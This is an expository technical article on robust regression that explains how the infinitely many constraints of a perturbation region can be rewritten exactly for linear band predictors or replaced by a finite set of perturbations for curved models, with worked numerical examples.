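# Training robust regression with a finite set of perturbations in place of infinitely many constraints

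## Robust regression and its infinitely many constraints

Regression predicts a number, the output, from one or more other numbers, the inputs. The usual method picks the function that best fits past examples and treats the values in those examples as exact. Robust regression drops that assumption and requires the function's predictions to hold under every small shift in an input or output within a stated limit, however unlikely the shift.

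The mathematics comes from robust optimization, a field that grew quickly after work by Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and El Ghaoui in the late 1990s. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) contrast it with stochastic optimization, which starts from a probability distribution over the unknown quantities. Robust optimization instead starts from a set of possible values and requires a solution that works for all of them. When the set is continuous, this means infinitely many constraints, which a computer can't check one by one.

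### One data point and a faulty instrument

Suppose an object has input u = 2 and output y = 5, and a straight line has slope 1.5 and intercept 1. The line predicts 1.5 × 2 + 1 = 4, so its error is 1. If we claim that outputs lie within 1.2 of the line, the claim holds for this object.

Now suppose the instrument that measures u can be off by up to 0.3 in either direction. A reading of 2.3 gives a prediction of 4.45 and a miss of 0.55. A reading of 1.7 gives a prediction of 3.55 and a miss of 1.45, so the claim fails. Either the limit has to grow from 1.2 to 1.45 or the line has to change.

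Every error between −0.3 and 0.3 places a separate constraint on the line, but only −0.3 matters here. This is easy to see because the model is a straight line and only one number varies. With forty inputs, or a curved model, the worst error is much harder to find.

### The band predictor and its training program

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, work with a model of just this kind. A band predictor returns an interval for the output instead of a single number. For a vector u of d inputs, the interval contains every y with

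|y − w·u − b| ≤ γ.

Here w is a vector of d weights, b is an offset, and γ is the half-width, the distance from the centre of the band to its edge (the paper calls it the width). Campi and colleagues fit the band by a version of support vector regression in which training also sets γ. Given N data points (uᵢ, yᵢ), the training program is:

minimize γ + τ‖w‖² + ρ Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to |yᵢ − w·uᵢ − b| − γ ≤ ξᵢ for i = 1, …, N, with γ ≥ 0 and every ξᵢ ≥ 0.

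The term γ penalizes width, since a narrow band is a more useful prediction. The term τ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, penalizes steep slopes. The remaining term penalizes points outside the band. Each data point has a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which it may break its constraint, and the term adds ρ per unit of slack. Slack is zero for a point inside the band and equals the vertical distance to the band for a point outside. The user picks τ and ρ, and the solver finds w, b, γ and the slacks.

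Without slack, a single outlier could make the whole band wide. With slack, widening the band by a small amount t adds t to the objective and reduces the slack penalty by ρt for each point outside the band. The optimal band therefore leaves at most 1/ρ points outside, because with more than that, widening it would lower the objective. Campi and colleagues give a synthetic example that fits this bound. They scattered 500 points around a wave and trained a curved version of the predictor (the kernel version described below). With ρ = 4, the bound is 1/4, so no points can lie outside, and the band had half-width 0.3765 and no points outside. With ρ = 0.05, the bound is 20, and the band had half-width 0.1998 and 19 points outside.

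### The perturbation region

The perturbation region A is the set of all changes to a data point that the predictor should withstand. Each change is a pair (δ, ε), where δ shifts the inputs and ε shifts the output. In the instrument example, A contains every δ from −0.3 to 0.3, with ε = 0. A more typical choice is a ball of radius r, which contains all pairs with ‖(δ, ε)‖ ≤ r in some norm. If all d inputs and the output can change, the region has D = d + 1 coordinates. In much of the literature, only the inputs change, as when someone alters an image before it is given to a classifier. Campi and colleagues allow both to change, and they let the region's shape and size vary between data points.

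Ordinary training does not account for A. In the same synthetic example, Campi and colleagues drew a disc around each of the 500 points, with a radius that varied along the wave and never exceeded 0.05. The wider band contained all 500 points, but 24 of the discs extended beyond it, and 67 extended beyond the narrower band.

The term "robust regression" can be confusing because statisticians also use it when their concern is bad training data. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, illustrate this concern with a least-squares line that a few outliers pull away from most of the points, and they mention that lab errors or misread variables can produce such outliers in medical records. The common remedy is a loss function that is less sensitive to outliers. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, list the Huber, Cauchy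 and absolute losses as examples and treat test-time perturbation separately. Campi and colleagues also distinguish training-time attacks, which alter the examples used for fitting, from deployment-time attacks, which alter the data that the finished model receives.

The region A describes changes that occur at deployment. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) makes this timing explicit by measuring a regression estimator's error under "future X-attacks". The measure takes the worst input within distance r of the true one, squares the difference between the prediction there and the correct value at the true input, and averages the result over the data distribution. When r = 0, it equals the ordinary squared-error risk.

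Robust training perturbs the training points, even though nobody has tampered with them, because they stand in for future points. New data come from the same distribution, so a band that contains the whole region around most training points has a decent chance of containing the region around a new one. The adversarial risk is the probability that a new data point has at least one perturbation in A that falls outside the band. Campi and colleagues bound this risk using a count of training points, taken after training, which they call the adversarial complexity.

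The two kinds of attack overlap when the corruption of the training data is small and systematic. Suppose a fixed rule moved every training example by at most r before anyone fitted the model. Each clean point then lies within r of its corrupted version, so the adversarial risk for a ball of radius r, computed on the corrupted data, is an upper bound on the chance of mispredicting a clean point. This argument does not cover a few gross outliers, which can lie at any distance from the truth.

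### Infinitely many constraints, or one maximum

To train for the whole region, replace the constraint of each data point by its version for all perturbations:

|yᵢ + ε − w·(uᵢ + δ) − b| − γ ≤ ξᵢ for all (δ, ε) in A.

All perturbed copies of a data point share one slack, so the program penalizes each point's worst violation rather than the sum of its violations. The program still has finitely many unknowns (the d weights, b, γ and the N slacks) but now has infinitely many constraints, which makes it a semi-infinite program. Campi and colleagues describe it as much harder to solve than the ordinary training program.

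The infinity itself is less of an obstacle than it looks. A set of numbers stays below a limit exactly when its largest member does. Define the worst-case residual of data point i as

Rᵢ(w, b) = the maximum of |yᵢ + ε − w·(uᵢ + δ) − b| over all (δ, ε) in A,

which exists whenever A is closed and bounded. The infinite family for point i then says the same thing as the one constraint Rᵢ(w, b) − γ ≤ ξᵢ, and the program is back to N constraints.

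The problem is also still convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't a global one. For any fixed perturbation, the residual's absolute value is a convex function of w and b, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. The solver does need a way to compute Rᵢ at every candidate it tries. Bertsimas and colleagues say that a robust problem is, for the most part, tractable when its set of allowed solutions is convex and has an efficient separation test, a procedure that takes a candidate and either confirms that it meets every constraint or produces something that rules it out. Computing the maximum and the perturbation that attains it provides such a test. They call a problem tractable if an equivalent problem has an algorithm whose worst-case running time is polynomial in the size of the input, and intractable if such an algorithm would imply P = NP, which most computer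 scientists believe to be false.

So the question for any robust regression is how hard the inner maximum is.

The worst-case residual sometimes has a formula. In the instrument example it was 1.45, which is the miss of 1 at the true input plus the largest error times the slope, 0.3 × 1.5. The linear band predictor has a similar formula whenever A is a ball. If only the inputs move, the worst-case residual is the ordinary one plus r times the dual norm of w (the largest value the linear function given by w takes on the unit ball of the original norm). If the output moves as well, w is replaced in the norm by (w, −1), where the extra entry is for the output, so the worst-case residual exceeds the ordinary one even when the line is flat. Bertsimas and colleagues report that linear constraints stay tractable for most uncertainty sets of practical interest. An ellipsoid leads to a second-order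 cone program and a polyhedron to a linear program, both standard problem types with fast solvers. Such an exact reformulation replaces the infinite set of constraints with a finite set that has the same solutions, so there is no need to sample perturbations.

**The maximum can be hard to compute even when the model is linear and ordinary least squares is easy.** Least squares fits a linear model by minimizing the sum of squared residuals over all data points. Its robust version minimizes the largest value this sum can reach when the whole data table may vary within a region. Jeyakumar and Li (2013) summarize what is known in *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints*. The problem can be solved efficiently if the region is a single ellipsoid and, under some regularity conditions, if it is the overlap of two. With more than two ellipsoids, the problem is generally intractable.

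The difficulty comes from maximizing a sum of squares. The sum is convex in the perturbation, so its maximum over a box is at one of the corners, and a box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners. One can maximize a linear function by picking the better end of each coordinate separately, which takes 30 choices. With a sum of squares the choices interact, and an uphill search can stop at a corner that beats its neighbours but isn't the best. The problem is solvable for a single ellipsoid, which Bertsimas and colleagues attribute to a "hidden convexity" that turns the maximum into a semidefinite program (a solvable convex problem over matrices). Jeyakumar and Li show that it remains solvable for a ball cut by flat faces if the data table has more rows than the faces have independent directions, provided that the region has an interior.

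The band predictor does not have this difficulty. Its constraint involves one data point and one number, and the absolute value of a number is the larger of the number and its negative. Computing Rᵢ therefore takes two linear maximizations, which are routine over a convex region with a manageable description, such as an intersection of many ellipsoids. The hardness of robust least squares is thus not a reason to sample perturbations for a linear band. The difficulty would return for a model that predicts several outputs at once and limits the length of the error vector.

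A kernel model can curve in its inputs because it replaces the straight line w·u with a weighted sum f(u) = Σₖ αₖ K(uₖ, u), where the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. With the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖u − u′‖²/σ²), each training input contributes a smooth bump, and the bumps add up to a curve. Yadav and colleagues, who study kernel classifiers, point out that these models are linear in the parameters α but not in the input. Training is therefore still convex, by the same argument as before, but the search for the worst perturbation isn't, because the curve can rise and fall several times inside A. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, call this inner maximum "non-concave and generally intractable" for kernel regression. Neural networks have the same problem, and their training isn't convex either.

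With one or two perturbed coordinates, a fine grid can determine to any practical accuracy whether a perturbation falls outside the band. Campi and colleagues recommend a grid when analytical methods fail. But ten grid values per coordinate make 100 points for D = 2 and ten billion for D = 10. In higher dimensions, practitioners mostly use local search, taking gradient steps that stay inside the region. If the search finds a perturbation outside the band, the band has failed, but finding none doesn't prove that the band holds.

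Ribeiro and colleagues recover a formula for the worst squared error by applying the perturbation in the feature space instead of the input space. The feature space is the possibly infinite-dimensional space in which a kernel model is linear. The worst squared error there is (|y − f(u)| + r‖f‖)², where r is the radius in that space and ‖f‖ measures how wiggly the function is. This is an upper bound on the squared error under any input change that moves the point by no more than r in feature space. The bound can be larger than the true worst case, so using the formula may sacrifice accuracy for robustness.

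### The finite program

The remaining option, and the common one, is to give up on the maximum and enforce the constraint at a few chosen changes. Call these the finite perturbation set Â, with M members (δⱼ, εⱼ). The program becomes:

minimize γ + τ‖w‖² + ρ Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to |yᵢ + εⱼ − w·(uᵢ + δⱼ) − b| − γ ≤ ξᵢ for j = 1, …, M and i = 1, …, N, with γ ≥ 0 and every ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Each data point now has M constraints but still one slack. A standard solver can handle this program as it did the original, and if the only change included is zero, Â = {0}, the program reduces to ordinary training. In their synthetic example, Campi and colleagues used M = 5 points per disc (the centre, top, bottom, left and right), which gives 2,500 constraints for 500 data points.

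The kernel version replaces w·(uᵢ + δⱼ) with f(uᵢ + δⱼ), and the weighted sum in f runs over the perturbed inputs as well as the original ones. The number of coefficients can therefore also grow by a factor of M. The program remains convex no matter how curved f is, because the solver evaluates f only at inputs fixed in advance.

The finite program loses the equivalence with A, so it can give too little protection or too much. In the instrument example, with the same line, suppose we enforce the constraint at errors of −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The largest miss at these errors is 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.3, so a band of half-width 1.3 satisfies every training constraint but still fails at a reading of 1.7. This happens because the points of Â leave part of A uncovered. The covering radius h, the greatest distance from any point of A to the nearest point of Â, is 0.1 here. If we instead enforce the constraint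 at −0.45 and 0.45, the half-width has to be 1.675, although 1.45 would be enough for every error the instrument can make. This extra width, or accuracy lost in the same way, is called conservatism.

For a linear model, protection depends on the convex hull of Â, the smallest convex set that contains its points. The finite set is an inner approximation if the hull lies inside A, and may then protect too little; it is an outer approximation if the hull contains A, and may then protect too much. Many finite sets are neither. For example, if A is a disc and Â consists of four points on the axes at 1.2 times the disc's radius, the hull is a diamond that extends 20 percent beyond the disc along the axes but reaches only about 85 percent of the way to its edge along the diagonals. These four points therefore protect too much against some perturbations and too little against others.

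## When the constraints can be rewritten exactly

An exact reformulation is often a smaller program than the finite one, so it makes sense to check whether the model and the region have one before choosing perturbations. The linear band predictor has one whenever A is a ball. The formula appeared above without proof, and the proof is short.

### The worst residual over a ball

Write e = y − w·u − b for the ordinary residual of a data point. After a perturbation (δ, ε), the residual becomes

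y + ε − w·(u + δ) − b = e − (w, −1)·(δ, ε).

So the perturbation (δ, ε) affects the residual only through its dot product with (w, −1). By the definition of the dual norm ‖·‖*, the absolute value of this dot product is at most r‖(w, −1)‖* for every perturbation in a ball of radius r. The absolute value of the residual is therefore at most |e| + r‖(w, −1)‖*.

Some perturbation reaches this limit. The ball is closed and bounded, so it contains a point where the dot product equals r‖(w, −1)‖*. It is also symmetric, so the opposite point gives the same value with a minus sign. One of the two points pushes the residual further in the direction it already has, and there the two terms add up. Hence

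R(w, b) = |y − w·u − b| + r‖(w, −1)‖*,

and the infinite family of constraints for data point i shrinks to

|yᵢ − w·uᵢ − b| + r‖(w, −1)‖* − γ ≤ ξᵢ.

The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so a Euclidean ball adds r√(1 + ‖w‖²). To pass this to a solver, introduce one new variable t with √(1 + ‖w‖²) ≤ t and split the absolute value into two linear inequalities:

(yᵢ − w·uᵢ − b) + rt − γ ≤ ξᵢ and −(yᵢ − w·uᵢ − b) + rt − γ ≤ ξᵢ.

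A larger t only tightens these inequalities, so raising t above the square root cannot improve the solution. The condition on t is a second-order cone constraint, which requires the length of a vector to be at most a variable, and the whole problem is a second-order cone program. With 500 data points, it has 1,000 linear inequalities and one cone constraint for the region. Using five perturbations per point instead would require 5,000 linear inequalities and still leave parts of the ball uncovered. If the radius varies between data points, each pair of inequalities uses its own rᵢ with the same t.

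The warning by Campi and colleagues about the difficulty of the semi-infinite program is fair for such programs in general, and for the curved band in their synthetic example, but not for a linear band with a ball for A. They come close to the exact form when they test whether a trained band contains a ball, by comparing r with the distance from the ball's centre to the nearest edge of the band. For a linear band and a centre inside it, this distance is (γ − |e|)/‖(w, −1)‖*. Requiring it to be at least r gives the constraint above with zero slack.

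### Boxes, diamonds and polytopes

A box lets each coordinate change by up to r independently. Its dual norm is the sum of absolute values, which for w is ‖w‖₁. The ℓ1 ball, a diamond in two dimensions, limits the sum of the absolute changes to r. Its dual norm is the largest absolute value, which for w is ‖w‖∞.

| Region A | Extra residual | What the solver receives |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ball | r√(1 + ‖w‖²) | Linear inequalities and one second-order cone constraint |
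| Box | r(1 + ‖w‖₁) | Linear inequalities |
| ℓ1 ball | r·max(1, ‖w‖∞) | Linear inequalities |
| Polytope, vertices known | Found by comparing the vertices | One constraint per vertex and data point |
| Polytope, faces known | Found by linear-programming duality | Linear inequalities with two extra vectors of unknowns |

If the perturbations affect only the inputs, the 1 drops out of the first three rows. If the coordinates have different limits, as with instruments of different precision, the norm applies to the weights (and the 1) after each is multiplied by the limit for its coordinate.

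A polytope is a bounded region with flat faces. A linear function takes its maximum over a polytope at a vertex, so a linear band that satisfies its constraints at every vertex satisfies them throughout the polytope. Using the vertices as the finite perturbation set therefore reformulates the constraints exactly. This works well when there are few vertices, but a D-dimensional box has 2^D of them.

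Duality avoids the list. Suppose the faces are given by inequalities G(δ, ε) ≤ g, with one row of the matrix G per face. Choose a vector λ of nonnegative numbers, one per face, such that Gᵀλ = −(w, −1). Multiplying each face's inequality by its entry in λ and adding them all up gives

−(w, −1)·(δ, ε) ≤ g·λ for every (δ, ε) in A.

A single λ bounds the effect of infinitely many perturbations, and by linear programming duality, the best λ gives the true maximum. The solver treats λ as another unknown and enforces (yᵢ − w·uᵢ − b) + g·λ − γ ≤ ξᵢ. A second vector, μ, with Gᵀμ = (w, −1), does the same for negative residuals. The same two vectors work for all N points because neither depends on the individual point.

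### One data point under three balls

Take a data point with inputs (1, 0.5) and output 5, and a model with weights (2, 2) and offset 1. The prediction is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the ordinary residual is 1. The vector (w, −1) is (2, 2, −1). Let r = 0.3.

| Ball | Dual norm of (2, 2, −1) | Worst change to (input 1, input 2, output) | Worst-case residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3 | (−0.2, −0.2, +0.1) | 1.9 |
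| Box | 5 | (−0.3, −0.3, +0.3) | 2.5 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | (−0.3, 0, 0) | 1.6 |

In the first row, the inputs become 0.8 and 0.3, the prediction falls to 3.2, the output rises to 5.1, and the difference is 1.9. Under the ℓ1 ball, the adversary does best by applying the whole budget to either one of the inputs, since their weights are equal.

With a band of half-width 2, this point satisfies the robust constraint under the Euclidean and ℓ1 balls but needs a slack of 0.5 under the box. The same radius r allows quite different perturbations depending on the norm, so r is hard to interpret unless the norm is also stated.

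In the same example, a natural choice of Â is zero and the six changes of ±0.3 along the three axes. Its convex hull is the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.3, so a linear band trained on these seven points accounts for a worst residual of 1.6. If the perturbations can lie anywhere in the Euclidean ball, the band underestimates the worst residual by 0.3.

### Robustness as a penalty on the weights

In the exact constraint for the band, the term r‖(w, −1)‖* is the same for every data point, provided they share one radius. It can therefore move from the constraints to the objective. Set γ₀ = γ − r‖(w, −1)‖*. The program then minimizes

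γ₀ + r‖(w, −1)‖* + τ‖w‖² + ρ Σᵢ ξᵢ

under the ordinary constraints |yᵢ − w·uᵢ − b| − γ₀ ≤ ξᵢ. One condition is that ρ exceeds 1/N. Otherwise the solver may prefer a negative γ₀, which has no meaning as a half-width. With that condition met, robust training amounts to ordinary training with an extra penalty on the weights, after which the band widens by r‖(w, −1)‖* on each side.

Statisticians call such penalties regularization and usually add them to prevent overfitting. The region determines the penalty. A Euclidean ball discourages steep slopes, much as the τ term already does. A box adds r‖w‖₁. The ℓ1 ball adds nothing that depends on w until some weight exceeds 1 in size, because until then the adversary cannot do better than moving the output.

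The link is older than the band predictor. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimized the worst-case residual when the data are known only to within a bound. Their method solves a second-order cone program, which takes about as much computation as one singular value decomposition (a standard matrix factorization). They interpret it as Tikhonov regularization, which penalizes the Euclidean length of the weights. If the square root of the sum of all squared changes to the inputs and outputs is at most r, the worst case is the length of the residual vector plus r√(1 + ‖w‖²), the same extra term as for the band. The bound on the data error therefore determines the strength of the penalty, which users otherwise have to tune.

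*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) sets a separate limit on the change to each column of the input table. Column k holds all the readings of input k, and the change to it is a vector of length at most cₖ. The worst case is then the length of the residual vector plus c₁|w₁| + … + c_d|w_d|. When the limits are equal, minimizing this sum is the Lasso, which shrinks the weights and sets some of them to zero (*A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, 2026). The Lasso normally uses the squared length of the residual vector, which gives the same solutions at a different penalty strength. The proof resembles the one for the band. The triangle inequality gives an upper limit, and the adversary reaches it by shifting every column along the current residual vector, with signs that make the shifts add up. Xu and colleagues use this result to explain why some weights are zero,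 since an input gets a nonzero weight if it stays relevant under every allowed disturbance.

Bertsimas and colleagues report a similar result for classification, where support vector machines with a norm penalty also solve a robust problem that has no penalty. For regression with outliers, *Linear Huber M-Estimator under Ellipsoidal Data Uncertainty* (2002) gives a second-order cone program for the Huber loss, so a single model can limit the influence of gross outliers and protect against small perturbations.

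### Where the penalty form fails

In both least-squares results, the adversary has one perturbation budget for all the data points and can use most of it on a single point. In the region A, each data point has its own ball, and any allowance unused at one point can't be transferred to another. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, worked out when this difference matters. The worst-case loss never exceeds the ordinary loss plus a suitable penalty, but it is often smaller. With a separate ball for each data point, the two are equal for the sum of absolute residuals and for the largest absolute residual, but not for least squares.

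An example with two data points shows the gap. Suppose only the inputs move, the ordinary residuals are 0 and 5, and r‖w‖* = 1. The worst residuals are 1 and 6, so their vector has length √37, about 6.08. The penalty form gives 5 + √2, about 6.41. The two values would match only if the ordinary residuals were equal in size.

The gap can grow with the amount of data. When every entry of the input table can move by the same amount, Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the worst-case least-squares loss lies between two penalized losses whose penalties differ by a factor of √N, which is about 22 for 500 points. They also show that the robust and penalized problems may share no solution at any penalty strength, so tuning a Lasso penalty is no substitute for robust training in these cases.

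**Losing the penalty form does not mean losing the exact form.** With a separate ball of radius r for each data point's inputs, the worst-case mean squared error is

(1/N) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − w·uᵢ − b| + r‖w‖*)².

This is convex in w and b, and computing it doesn't require sampling perturbations. Robust least squares is hard over a general region, but here each perturbation affects only one term of the sum, so the maximum splits into N easy maximizations.

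Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connect the two kinds of budget. Distributionally robust regression minimizes the expected loss under the worst probability distribution within a given distance of the data. Their distance is the Wasserstein distance of order p, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They allow the inputs to move but not the outputs. For p from 2 to infinity, they prove that the worst-case expected loss equals the largest value of

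(1/N) Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖*)²,

where eᵢ is the ordinary residual of point i and the adversary picks the radii tᵢ ≥ 0 subject to ((1/N) Σᵢ tᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ r. At p = ∞, every point gets the full radius r, and the formula becomes the worst-case mean squared error above. At p = 2, it becomes the square of (root-mean-square residual + r‖w‖*). If the norm on the inputs is the box norm, this gives the square-root Lasso, a variant of the Lasso that needs no estimate of the noise level.

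With p = 2 in the two-point example, the adversary can shift the first point's whole allowance to the second, giving the second a radius of √2·r. The residuals are then 0 and 5 + √2, so the residual vector has length of about 6.41. The penalty form, which overstated the threat when each point had its own ball, is therefore correct for a shared budget.

Stefansson and colleagues show that, for the whole family, a radius chosen without knowing the noise level still gives good error rates. Their result concerns accuracy on unperturbed data, for which the radius shrinks as N grows. When the goal is protection against perturbations, the radius should match the expected perturbation, as Ribeiro and colleagues advise in their paper on kernels. If the perturbation comes from instrument error, this radius should not shrink as N grows, because collecting more data doesn't make the instrument more precise.

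### Solvers for large linear problems

An exact form can still be slow to solve. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) predicted a trait of 504 wheat lines from whole-genome data. The general-purpose solver CVXPY had not converged after a day, while their solver took less than five minutes. Methods from deep learning scale to such problems, but they converge slowly because they don't use the structure of the linear case.

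For regression, their solver turns the worst-case squared error into a series of ridge regressions, which are least-squares problems with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. It uses the fact that, for positive a and c, (a + c)² is the minimum of a²/η + c²/(1 − η) over η between 0 and 1, reached at η = a/(a + c). Here a is |eᵢ| and c is r‖w‖*. With each ηᵢ fixed, the sum contains only squares, so the problem is a weighted ridge regression. For the box, whose dual norm is ‖w‖₁, the same identity splits that norm into squares too. The solver alternates between fitting w and updating the ηᵢ. The weight on data point i is 1/ηᵢ = 1 + r‖w‖*/|eᵢ|, which grows without bound as the residual approaches zero, so a practical version adds a small constant to keep the weights finite.

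On the wheat data, the model explained 35 percent of the variance in the trait with a default radius, compared with 38 percent for a Lasso tuned by cross-validation. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. This test of ordinary accuracy suggests that the robust form predicts nearly as well as the Lasso on these data.

These solvers handle squared error and classification losses but not the slacks of the band predictor, so a band over a whole genome would need a new solver. A general solver can easily handle a band with a few dozen inputs and a few thousand data points.

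### Moving the perturbation into feature space

The derivation for the ball fails for a kernel model, which is curved in its inputs. The feature-space perturbation of Ribeiro and colleagues gets around this for the band as well as for squared error. With a feature-space radius s, the constraint becomes

|yᵢ − f(uᵢ) − b| + s‖f‖ − γ ≤ ξᵢ.

This is again a second-order cone program, with only N coefficients.

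The adversary in this program is stronger than one that can only change the input. Small changes to an input produce a curved set of points in feature space. If s is large enough, the ball of radius s around the original point contains that set, but it also contains points that no input can produce, and the model has to guard against those too.

For the Gaussian kernel, the squared distance between two inputs in feature space is 2 − 2K(u, u′), so an input change of length r moves the point in feature space by √(2 − 2exp(−r²/σ²)). In the synthetic example, where the kernel width σ is 2 and the largest input radius is 0.05, the feature-space radius s has to be about 0.035. Ribeiro and colleagues give a conversion table for several kernels, but its Gaussian, exponential and Laplacian rows are missing a square because the derivation treats 2 − 2K as the distance instead of the squared distance.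 For σ = 2 and s = 0.1, the printed formula gives a protected input radius of 0.45, about three times the correct value of 0.14.

For a single Gaussian bump of height 1 with σ = 2, the stronger adversary adds 0.035 to every residual, because ‖f‖ = 1 and s = 0.035. But a shift of 0.05 in the input changes the prediction by at most 0.021, on the steepest part of the bump, and by only 0.0006 at the top. The feature-space term does not shrink where the curve is flat, so the band is wider than it needs to be over most of its length.

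Ribeiro and colleagues still found the method effective against input perturbations. They tested it on Abalone, a standard regression benchmark, and measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean. A model with feature-space radius 0.01 scored 0.40 under input changes of Euclidean length up to 0.1, and its score on clean data was 0.56, close to the 0.57 of ordinary kernel ridge regression. Raising the radius to 0.1 lowered the clean score to 0.38, but this model scored highest when every input could move by 0.1, with 0.30 compared to −0.16 for ordinary ridge regression.

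Models trained directly on perturbed inputs did worse, reaching 0.27 under the Euclidean attack. This is barely above the 0.26 of ridge regression with no robust training, which suggests that the direct training was not working well. The paper also gives the training radius as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another. The authors suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimize. The comparison is a reason to try feature-space training, but weak evidence against using a well-chosen finite set of input perturbations.

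### Which cases still need a finite set

The following checks settle most cases:

1. If only the output changes, by at most r, the worst-case residual is the ordinary one plus r for any model, including a neural network. No finite set is needed.
2. If the model is linear in the inputs that change and A is a ball, an ellipsoid or a polytope with a manageable number of faces, use the exact form.
3. If the model is linear and A is a polytope with few vertices, use the vertices as Â. If A is known only through examples, such as a log of past instrument errors, those examples are the only set available, and the model has no guarantee outside their convex hull.
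4. If the model is linear but predicts several outputs and limits the length of the error vector, the shape of A decides. Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2002), in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems*, report that constraints of this type usually become NP-hard when the region is a box or an intersection of ellipsoids. They offer a semidefinite program as an approximation, and a finite set is the alternative.
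5. If the model is curved in the inputs that change, use a finite set, unless the extra width of the feature-space form is acceptable.

In the last case, the finite set only has to cover the inputs, because the output change ε enters the residual linearly even when f is curved and can be handled exactly. Suppose A is a Euclidean ball of radius r over inputs and output together. For each input change δⱼ in the finite set, the output can still change by up to √(r² − ‖δⱼ‖²), and adding this amount to the absolute residual at uᵢ + δⱼ covers every such change. For the discs in the synthetic example of Campi and colleagues, three input changes (−r, 0 and r) with output allowances of 0, r and 0 give the same protection as their five points. Adding ±r/2 with an allowance of 0.87r would cover more of the disc with only two more constraints per data point. The same reduction applies to any input in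 which the model is linear, so the points of  are needed only along the coordinates where the model is nonlinear.

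## Choosing a fixed set of perturbations

A fixed set must be chosen before training, when the weights are still unknown, so it has to work for any w the solver might choose. For a linear predictor, how well it does this depends only on the set's geometry. A linear band over a ball has the exact form and doesn't need a finite set, but the geometry still matters for curved predictors. A smooth curve is almost straight across a small region, so a set that protects linear predictors poorly will also protect many curved ones poorly.

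### What the M constraints protect

Let a₁, …, a_M be the members of Â, and let v be the vector (w, −1). As in the proof for the ball, a perturbation a changes the residual from e to e − v·a. Suppose |e − v·aⱼ| ≤ γ + ξ for every j. Any point a in the convex hull of Â is a weighted average of the aⱼ, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The residual at a is the same weighted average of the residuals at the aⱼ, so it also lies between −(γ + ξ) and γ + ξ. The M constraints therefore guarantee this bound for every perturbation in the hull.

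The M constraints guarantee nothing outside the convex hull of Â. For any change outside the hull, some flat boundary separates it from all of Â. A band whose edge runs along this boundary (tilted slightly if the boundary is vertical) meets all M constraints but fails at that change. For a linear band, the constraint at a point of Â inside the hull of the others, such as the centre, is redundant because the other constraints already imply it.

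In *Robust counterparts of inequalities containing sums of maxima of linear functions*, Gorissen and den Hertog (2013) extend the argument beyond linear residuals to any constraint whose left-hand side is convex in the perturbation, since a convex function takes its maximum at an extreme point of the region. They credit Bienstock and Özbay with the idea for constraints of their type. The argument therefore covers a linear model with several outputs and a limit on the total error, a case that often has no exact form of manageable size.

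Gorissen and den Hertog also warn against giving each residual in such models its own worst-case variable and adding these variables up. Suppose a model has two outputs, and an input error δ between −1 and 1 changes their residuals to 1 + δ and 1 − δ. The sum of the absolute residuals is 2 for every δ, because one residual shrinks as the other grows. Separate worst-case variables give 2 + 2 = 4, whereas enforcing the constraint on the sum at δ = −1 and δ = 1 gives the correct value of 2. Gorissen and den Hertog found this shortcut in many published models, mostly with no mention of the conservatism it causes.

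### One slack for all copies of a data point

The finite program uses a shared slack, whereas ordinary data augmentation treats perturbed copies as new training data and gives each copy its own slack. The solver therefore minimizes a different objective in each case.

For example, suppose a data point has a residual of 0.2 from a line with slope 1, and either its input or its output can change by ±0.1. The residual is 0.3 when the input falls or the output rises, 0.1 when the input rises or the output falls, and 0.2 when neither changes. If the band has half-width 0.25, two of the five copies lie outside it, each by 0.05. The penalty is 0.05ρ if the copies share one slack, and 0.10ρ under augmentation, where each copy has its own. Adding more copies near the worst ones would raise the augmentation penalty further, although the worst-case residual would stay the same.

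The widening argument from ordinary training shows that a shared slack leaves at most 1/ρ data points with a copy outside the band, whereas augmentation leaves at most 1/ρ copies outside. With ρ = 0.05, the limits are 20 data points and 20 copies, and when M = 5 those 20 copies could come from as few as four data points. Dividing ρ by M doesn't make the two limits equivalent, because augmentation then allows up to 100 copies outside, which could belong to 100 different data points. When ρ is greater than 1, neither program leaves any copies outside, and both have the same solution.

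Augmentation with random noise is weaker still when the loss is squared error. *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* (Rajput, Feng and colleagues, 2019) cites Bishop's 1995 result that training with noise amounts, on average, to Tikhonov regularization. For a linear model with weights w, residual e and D perturbed inputs, noise of length r in a random direction gives an average squared residual of e² + r²‖w‖²/D, while the worst case is (|e| + r‖w‖)². Even for a data point with zero residual, the average penalty is only 1/D of the worst-case penalty.

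### Five points around a disc

Campi and colleagues illustrate three kinds of Â for a ball: points well inside it (which give less conservative solutions), a few points on its edge, and a denser set. The five-point set in their synthetic example (the centre and the four axis points) is of the second kind. How much of the ball's worst case this set misses depends on the slope.

With the residual still 0.2 and the slope still 1, let A be the disc of radius r = 0.1 around the data point. The exact formula for the ball gives a worst-case residual of 0.2 + 0.1 × √2 = 0.341, which the adversary reaches by lowering the input and raising the output by 0.071 each. The largest residual at the five points is 0.300. A band just wide enough for these points protects the data point only against changes of length up to 0.071, or 71 percent of the intended radius.

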